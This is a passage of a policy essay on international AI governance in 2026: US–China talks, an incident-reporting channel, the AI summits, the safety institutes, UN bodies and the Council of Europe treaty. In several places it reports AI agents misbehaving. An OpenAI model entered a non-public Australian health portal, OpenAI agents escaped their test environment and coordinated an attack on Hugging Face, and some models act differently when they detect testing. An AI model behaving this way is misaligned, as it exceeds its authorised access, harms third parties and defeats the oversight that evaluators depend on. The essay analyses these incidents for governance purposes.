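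The Chinese account does not mention military decisions. Global Times (2026), citing the state news agency Xinhua, reports Xi as saying the two countries should guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always stays under human control. This principle is broad enough to cover the agreement Bessent described, but it does not commit China to any particular limit on its armed forces. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement after the talks included that agreement.

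Bessent may have described the conversation accurately, since leaders sometimes agree on more in private than their governments are ready to publish. But other officials cannot carry out an agreement whose terms they have not seen, and China could later deny accepting it. The 2024 nuclear statement is narrower but firmer because both governments put the same principle in writing.

TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it. Even a clear rule might achieve little in combat, because an officer who approves every target within two seconds is involved in the decision but probably has little influence on it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations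 unless governments specified which decisions humans had to make.

### The round due in November

The presidents' conversation in Shenzhen touched on AI, but the Chinese account did not present it as a session of the AI dialogue. By 17 November the two governments had not announced a date for a separate session. United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, then reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* ("China–US AI dialogue begins") that both sides had confirmed the next round for 27 November. It reported that their teams had been working out the agenda and participants, in person and online, as part of the trade consultations.

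Other outlets do not seem to have confirmed that date. A caption on Gilad Abiri's 24 November article in Caixin, a Chinese business publication, still described the round as due that month. Abiri wanted the two governments to next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system, which is close to Bessent's proposal.

Neither government is known to have since announced that the round took place. They may have held it privately or postponed it. The September session is therefore the only round of the new dialogue both governments have acknowledged, and its main product is the incident channel. There is no public sign that anyone has tested or used it. In Shenzhen the two governments agreed to write an action plan for what Beijing calls a relationship of strategic stability. If the plan covers the AI talks, it could give them a timetable.

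On 16 November, just before the summit, the US Commerce Department tightened its chip controls with an interim rule. The rule restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced AI chips, including chips they rent in data centres abroad, and increased scrutiny of chip exports to several other countries. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. The Treasury leads the AI talks for the United States, and according to Mint it also directed and wrote the rule with the National Security Council.

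Bessent said that competition had nothing to do with agreeing to keep humans in charge of major military operations, and that the American lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. China has some reason to disagree, since American restrictions were its main complaint in Geneva. He Weiwen, a trade specialist at a Beijing think tank, told Global Times that the United States needed to take concrete steps to address the friction it had caused.

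The presidents met three days after the new rule, but this is weak evidence that AI talks can survive disputes over chips, because a summit is hard to cancel at three days' notice and the leaders had many other reasons to attend. A better test would be whether the working-level round went ahead on time.

### What unofficial talks have changed

Private talks between experts can continue when governments are not speaking, and the best-known precedent is the Pugwash conferences. Twenty-two scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in the Canadian village of Pugwash in 1957 to discuss nuclear weapons. At a Pugwash conference in September 1962, American and Soviet scientists proposed placing sealed seismic stations in each other's countries. The stations would help detect underground nuclear tests without requiring foreign staff. That December, Khrushchev offered to accept three of them.

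An idea can rarely be traced from a private meeting to a leader's offer within three months. Even so, the stations did not resolve the dispute over inspections, and the 1963 treaty did not cover underground tests. In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), the political scientist Matthew Evangelista argues that contacts among scientists also helped change Soviet views on missile defence. That influence is harder to isolate because Soviet leaders had other reasons to want the ABM Treaty, including the cost of competing with the United States.

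The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began in Britain in October 2023, bring together leading Chinese and Western scientists. In Beijing in March 2024, the participants, who included Yoshua Bengio and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao, proposed red lines for AI. They said, for example, that no system should copy or improve itself without human approval, and that none should help someone build weapons of mass destruction. In Venice that September, they called for national AI safety authorities to agree on incident reporting and emergency plans.

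The US–China incident channel resembles part of the Venice proposal, but there is no public evidence that the proposal led to the channel. The accidents involving OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026 would explain the governments' interest just as well. Xi's phrase in Shenzhen about keeping AI under human control is not evidence of the scientists' influence either, because a Chinese government code of AI ethics contained almost the same words in 2021, two years before these dialogues began.

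Other results are modest but easier to trace. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua CISS have run an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security since 2019, and in 2024 they published a joint glossary of AI terms. A similar glossary could help officials decide what counts as an incident or a major military action. Sullivan considers such exchanges valuable but no substitute for even modest direct talks between governments. Experts can also support those talks by testing wording that officials are not yet free to propose.

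### An American agent in an Australian portal

An accident in June 2026, before the two governments had agreed on the incident channel, shows that the channel would need prompt reporting and that it leaves out affected third countries. During an internal OpenAI training and evaluation exercise, one of the company's models got into non-public parts of Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. OpenAI said it found no evidence that individual patient records had been accessed, according to EconoTimes. The Australian government was not told about the accident until September.

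Bessent describes the channel as a way for either government to warn the other about a serious incident involving its own models. If it had already existed, Washington would have had to send the alert, but could not have done so until OpenAI recognised the intrusion and reported it. Without the domestic reporting rules that Triolo considers necessary, even an instant channel would have made little difference if OpenAI had taken weeks to tell the government.

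American officials would then have had to decide whether the incident concerned China. It would have failed Triolo's test, because the portal was in neither country, and Chan's test, because there was no known serious harm. The officials would probably not have told Beijing. Any warning they did send would have gone to China, which the agent had not affected, and not to Australia.

If the same agent had entered a Chinese government health portal, the channel could have been very useful. Chinese investigators might have traced the activity to an American company and concluded that the United States was spying. Washington could have used the channel to explain the accident early and help them remove the agent. The investigators would still have had to decide whether to believe the explanation, since a government caught spying might give the same one. Logs from OpenAI could have supported it,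 but sharing them might have revealed how the company tests its models.

Australia is a close American ally, so Washington could warn it through existing diplomatic and intelligence contacts, and a separate agreement could require Washington to do so. But agents on the internet can reach almost any country, and many governments have no such relationship with the United States or China. They would depend on one of the two choosing to pass on a warning. Egypt was in that position during the 1967 war, when Johnson sent Moscow a message about the aircraft heading for the USS Liberty and Kosygin forwarded it to President Nasser.

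For nuclear accidents, a multilateral treaty offers an alternative to bilateral channels. When the Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, workers at a Swedish power station detected the radiation before the Soviet Union publicly acknowledged the accident two days later. Governments then negotiated the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, under which a state must notify potentially affected states of an accident, either directly or through the IAEA. The convention took effect that October, six months after the explosion.

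A similar convention for AI would have required the United States to warn Australia. It would have to rely more on the developer's government than the nuclear convention does, because a country can measure radiation crossing its border but may never notice an AI agent in its networks. It would also need rules for companies, since the deadline for governments to give notice could begin only once OpenAI had told the US government what happened.

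## What AI summits and United Nations bodies have delivered

A convention on reporting AI accidents would need a forum where many governments meet. Since 2023, governments have created several forums that could prepare such a convention. These have produced useful shared science, many voluntary pledges and almost no binding duties.

| Forum | Who takes part | How it decides | Main product | Leading power that declined |
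|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI summits, 2023–2026 | 28 countries at first, nearly 90 by 2026 | The host drafts a text and each state chooses whether to endorse it | Declarations and company pledges | China in 2024, the United States in 2025 |
| Network of AI institutes | Nine countries and the EU | Agreement among members | Joint tests | China is not a member |
| International AI Safety Report | Over 100 experts, with advisers from about 30 countries | The chair and writers settle the text | Reports in 2025 and 2026 | The United States did not back the 2026 report |
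| UN scientific panel | 40 experts | The General Assembly appoints them and they write independently | Preliminary report, July 2026 | The United States voted against it |
| UN Global Dialogue | All UN members | Discussion without votes | Meeting in Geneva, July 2026 | The United States called it an overreach |
| Military AI summits | 60 to 90 countries | Each state chooses whether to endorse | Non-binding principles | China in 2024, both powers in 2026 |
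| Council of Europe convention | European states and others that helped draft it | States sign and ratify | Binding duties, mainly on governments | China took no part; the United States signed but has not ratified |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 founding members | Not explained at the signing | A founding agreement | The United States |

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Britain held the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, joined the EU in signing a declaration that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". A smaller group of governments, which did not include China, agreed with leading AI companies that states should help test new models before release.

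At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies, including the Chinese developer Zhipu (now Z.ai), promised to publish their plans for handling severe risks. Separately, 27 countries and the EU said they would work out shared thresholds for when a model would pose a severe risk without safeguards, and they intended to have proposals ready for the next summit. China attended but did not sign the countries' statement.

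That summit, in Paris in February 2025, adopted no thresholds. France had renamed it the AI Action Summit and gave much of the programme to investment, jobs and public services. About sixty countries, including China, endorsed the final statement, but the United States and Britain refused. Vice President Vance warned against excessive regulation, while the British government wanted the statement to cover national security more fully.

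Nearly ninety countries and international organisations, including the United States, China and Britain, endorsed the New Delhi declaration from India's AI Impact Summit in February 2026. The declaration dealt mostly with spreading the benefits of AI and access to computing, and everything in it was voluntary. The United States could endorse it because it committed countries to so little, even though President Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the summit that his government rejected global governance of AI.

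The summits therefore gained members as they lost their focus on catastrophic risk. The priorities of the hosts and of the governments that joined later both partly explain this. The more than 1,500 written submissions to the UN's own AI meeting showed a similar pattern. EIN Presswire's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026) reports that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. A forum that gives every government an equal say will probably spend much of its time on access to AI, even if it was founded to address catastrophic risk.

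### Whether companies kept their pledges

The companies that signed the Seoul commitments were supposed to publish their safety frameworks before the Paris summit. Twenty had signed by then, and twelve had published something by around the time of the summit. Elon Musk's xAI issued only a draft, missed its own May 2025 deadline for a final version, and published one that August.

Google had a framework, but sixty British parliamentarians accused it of breaking its Seoul promise to be open about its testing. The company made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and did not publish safety results until weeks later. It had called the early version experimental, which shows how easily a company can dispute when a voluntary promise applies.

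The most systematic check covers earlier promises that companies made to the White House in 2023. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) scored sixteen companies on what they had publicly disclosed. The average score was 53 per cent, and the highest was OpenAI's, at 83 per cent. On protecting model weights from theft, the average was only 17 per cent. A company that protected its weights well but disclosed nothing about it would also have scored badly, so the study measures openness better than safety.

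Publishing a plan is also much easier than controlling a model. OpenAI had a published framework when its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Outsiders could hold the company to that framework, but it did not keep the agents inside their test environment.

### What the institutes have tested

Britain and the United States set up national AI safety institutes after Bletchley, and other governments followed. In November 2024 the American government brought ten of them together in San Francisco as an international network. Besides Britain and the United States, the members were Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea.

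For their first joint exercise, several institutes ran the same tests on Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta, to see whether different teams would get comparable results. Singapore led a later exercise that tested two open-weight models in ten languages. The testers found that safeguards were often somewhat weaker outside English, and that people still had to check the automated scoring. In 2025 the institutes began testing agents for fraud, leaks of sensitive information and hacking.

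This work is useful because two governments cannot agree on what level of ability is dangerous if their tests give different results. But the joint exercises mostly used models that anyone could already download. The American and British institutes tested unreleased frontier models as a pair, starting with versions of Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024. In the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ed Miliband described the British institute as still working "hand in glove" with the United States and the leading companies.

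In 2025 Britain replaced "safety" with "security" in its institute's name, and the United States renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. That December the members also dropped "safety" from the network's name, in favor of measurement and evaluation. The new name may have made it easier for the United States to stay, and the testing continued.

### Two scientific assessments

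The Bletchley governments also commissioned the International AI Safety Report, chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. About a hundred experts wrote the first full edition, published in January 2025, and some thirty countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN nominated an advisory panel. China and the United States both took part. The United States did not back the second edition, published in February 2026, but China again had a representative among the advisers. The second edition reported that some models can detect when they are being tested and behave differently, which is a growing problem for anyone trying to verify an agreement.

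The UN now has its own scientific panel on AI. Member states proposed the panel and an annual AI dialogue in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Pushing For Global Consensus On Setting The Rules For AI* (2026). The General Assembly set up both by consensus in August 2025.

That consensus ended when the Assembly had to appoint the panel's members. Secretary-General António Guterres recommended forty people from more than 2,600 candidates, including two Americans and two Chinese. The United States asked for a recorded vote. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against it. AP (2026) reports that America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China. An American diplomat, Lauren Lovelace, said her country would "not cede authority over AI" to bodies that authoritarian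 governments might influence.

Governments cede no authority to the panel. Its job is to produce an annual report that brings together existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). Members serve for three years in a personal capacity. The American objection makes more sense as a worry about what the panel might lead to, since governments that agree on the danger may then ask for common rules.

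Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel, with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, and some of the panel's work overlaps with the older report. The panel's members took three months to produce a preliminary assessment, released on 1 July 2026, which warned that safeguards were not keeping up with capabilities. In September they published a brief on misbehaving agents, which explained how OpenAI's agents had escaped and coordinated the Hugging Face attack. Two months after the event, the brief allowed governments without an AI institute to learn what had happened from experts they had helped to appoint.

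### A dialogue with 170 countries

The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. More than 4,200 people from nearly 170 countries attended. The Dialogue covers only civilian AI and meets next in New York in May 2027.

The meeting ended with general calls for inclusive governance and a narrower digital divide. Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) mentions no commitment by any government there. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) compares the written statements and finds little common ground. The EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI rules grounded in human rights law, while the statement of the Group of 77 and China, which speaks for most developing countries, did not mention human rights. Access to the technology was a recurring theme, but the statements contained very little on which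 forum should keep AI from threatening peace and security.

Annalena Baerbock, then president of the UN's most inclusive body, the General Assembly, said that agreement among 193 states is "almost impossible" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*). She urged governments and companies to move ahead in smaller coalitions without waiting for a global framework (Donmez, 2026, *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm*). Her position is close to the case for staged agreements.

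In November 2026 UN member states split even over a resolution supporting the panel and the dialogue. Russia introduced it in the Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic questions. The committee approved it by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions according to the UN, though Russian outlets, including Vedomosti, report 42. China, India and Brazil voted in favour.

EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) describes the objections. Ireland, for the EU, said the text tried to influence a separate UN process before states had discussed the substance. Canada, Australia and New Zealand complained mainly about procedure. The United States thought the draft favoured particular technologies. Zambia abstained because poorer countries had no secured funding to take part in the New York meeting.

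The full Assembly is due to vote on the text in December. In February the United States was almost alone in opposing the panel. Nine months later it voted against a Russian text alongside many of the allies that had supported the panel. Opponents of the Russian text had begun to fight over who would direct the panel, but they had not turned against it.

### Votes on military AI

The General Assembly also votes on military AI, though its resolutions do not bind states. In December 2025 it voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, to demand human control and oversight of the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons, including those that use AI. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) lists the United States, Russia, Britain and France among the nine opponents.

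The United States, Britain and France had already accepted that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. India has also accepted this principle and repeated it at the UN in October 2026, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). The resolution covers much more than that decision, because communications systems include many automatic functions. A large majority supported the resolution, although four of the five recognised nuclear powers had rejected its rule.

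A milder resolution shows how the American position changed. In November 2024 an Assembly committee encouraged states to discuss military AI and share good practice. The United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain* records 165 votes in favour, with only Russia and North Korea against. A year later the full Assembly voted 167 to 5 to hold informal exchanges on the subject in Geneva, with the United States among those against.

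Governments have also held a separate series of summits on responsible military AI. At The Hague in 2023, about sixty countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a call to action. In Seoul in September 2024, a similar number endorsed a more detailed text, but China did not. The text included the principle of human control over the use of nuclear weapons, which Xi and Biden both affirmed when they met in Lima two months later. China was apparently more willing to affirm the principle with Washington than to endorse a longer document written by others. At the third summit, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of 85 countries endorsed the resulting document, and neither the United States nor China did.

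The UN's talks on regulating AI-based weapons have also slowed. In November 2026 governments put the discussion off until 2028, according to Vzglyad, a Russian newspaper.

### The companies go to the Security Council

The Security Council is the only UN body that can impose duties on every member state. It had discussed AI before, but according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), its meeting on 23 September 2026 was the first specifically about safety risks from increasingly capable systems, including loss of human control. France, which held the Council's presidency that month, invited Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face to speak.

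Their requests overlapped a good deal. Bengio wanted a common definition of an AI incident and a shared way to report one. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for common standards for measuring capabilities, and for fast systems to report and classify incidents, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed narrow agreements that every state could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. He also wanted ways for states to evaluate frontier models and verify commitments. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face called for stronger standards on disclosing incidents, but he thought the greatest danger was that only a few companies and countries would have powerful AI, according to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026).

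Amodei's proposed ban would add little to existing law because the Biological Weapons Convention already forbids states from developing biological weapons by any method. The ban could be more useful if it required governments to make AI developers test for the danger and block it.

The governments disagreed more than the speakers did. France wanted states to write rules together under the UN. Russia's representative said that each state should decide on its own controls and that international talks must work by consensus, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report. Kratsios said that rapid progress was no reason to pause development or constrain it with "new global governance structures", according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*. The meeting was a briefing and created no duties. The United States, Russia and China could each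 veto any resolution that tried to create them.

### What Washington and Beijing will accept

President Trump repeated the American position at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, telling the other leaders, "We oppose any form of globalist regulation" (Daily Sabah, *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*). He called AI "almost completely good" but said its bad elements needed careful management. The day before, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, called the lack of global governance an "enormous risk".

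Trump was still willing to talk about risk. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that, on the same day, China's foreign ministry recorded him as calling for cooperation on "super intelligence" in his meeting with Xi. His government also works with Britain on testing and has agreed to the incident channel with Beijing. It rejects a body in which other states could outvote it or build rules over time.

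China supports the UN and wants to avoid a slowdown. At the Security Council, its ambassador, Fu Cong, attacked technology "cliques" and promoted open-source development, but also called for stronger regulation and emergency response mechanisms, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). In September, Amodei and other Western executives urged the industry to slow down, and some also asked Washington to restrict chip sales to China. Tiền Phong's *Hội đồng Bảo an Liên Hợp Quốc sắp họp về AI* ("UN Security Council to meet on AI") reports that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman replied that "threat narratives" and malicious competition would only make cooperation harder.

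Beijing was rejecting a proposal that would have left China behind, so its reply does not show how it would respond to an offer of equal limits. Still, supporting the UN has required little sacrifice from China so far, because no UN body has asked Chinese developers to stop anything.

China has also founded an organisation outside the UN, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which it proposed in July 2025. At that year's Asia-Pacific leaders' summit, which Trump did not attend, Xi promoted it as a body that could set rules and make AI a "public good", according to Reuters' *China's Xi Uses APEC to Challenge US on AI, Trade* (2025). On 16 July 2026, 29 countries, including Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia and Kazakhstan, signed the founding agreement in Shanghai (Gokce, *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai*, 2026).

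Guterres attended the signing ceremony, and the agreement endorses the purposes of the UN Charter. EIN Presswire's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) lists broad aims, such as safe and fair development, but no limits on developers. If the organisation offers training and computing to its members, it could attract many poorer countries. It would then compete with the UN programmes that China says it wants to strengthen.

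### The one binding treaty

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, has produced the first binding international treaty on AI. The treaty opened for signature in September 2024, and the United States, Britain and the EU signed on the first day. It needs five ratifications to take effect, including at least three from Council members. A year after opening, it still did not have them.

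The convention requires governments to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when they use AI, and to assess the risks. It does little to constrain frontier developers. It lets each state decide how to deal with private companies, excludes national defence, and allows states to exempt activities that protect national security. It also exempts most research on systems not yet in use. A laboratory could therefore train a dangerous model without its government breaking the convention.

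Canada, Israel, Japan and the United States helped draft the convention, and its exemptions made it easier for them to accept. China did not take part in the talks. The convention shows that a medium-sized group can write binding AI law in about two years, but this group left out the subjects where binding law would be hardest to agree on.

### Do norms and measurement lead to treaties?

Defenders of these forums reply that before governments can agree on a treaty, they need a common account of the problem, a way to measure it and some shared idea of acceptable conduct. Climate policy partly followed this path. Governments created a scientific panel in 1988 and signed a framework convention in 1992, though binding emissions targets took longer.

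Nuclear testing is a closer comparison. In 1976 the disarmament committee in Geneva set up a group of seismologists to work out how countries could share earthquake data to detect underground explosions. The group ran worldwide trials over the next two decades, and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 adopted its methods for a monitoring network. Although the treaty has never taken effect, the network operates and has detected every North Korean nuclear test.

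The seismologists were practising the measurements that a treaty would need. The AI institutes have practised comparing models' safeguards and abilities, but they have not yet jointly tested ways to confirm the size of a training run or find an undeclared one. This is the obvious gap in their work if they want to prepare for limits on development.

The international record on norms since Bletchley is poor. Governments did not deliver the thresholds they had planned for Paris. Support for the military AI principles fell from about 60 countries to 35, and the United States turned against UN discussions that it had not opposed in 2024.

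The best evidence in defence of the summits comes from domestic law. In September 2025, California passed an act that requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents to the state. The EU's AI Act places similar duties on the most capable models, and its code of practice asks developers for a framework much like those companies had promised in Seoul. Meta, which had signed the Seoul commitments, refused to sign the code, but the law applies to it anyway. The pledges gave legislators a model that companies had already called workable, and they became law without a treaty in less than two years in places where the leading developers are based or want to sell.

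These laws do not cover a Chinese developer that stays out of both markets, and they do not oblige the United States to warn Australia about an escaped agent. A shared definition of an incident would help with such warnings, and it may be the most achievable next step. Bengio and Altman both asked the Security Council for common ways to classify incidents, and the US–China channel still has no public definition. The UN panel has described one major case in detail. Its members could propose a definition before the New York dialogue in May 2027, and the United States and China could use it without accepting UN authority over their companies.
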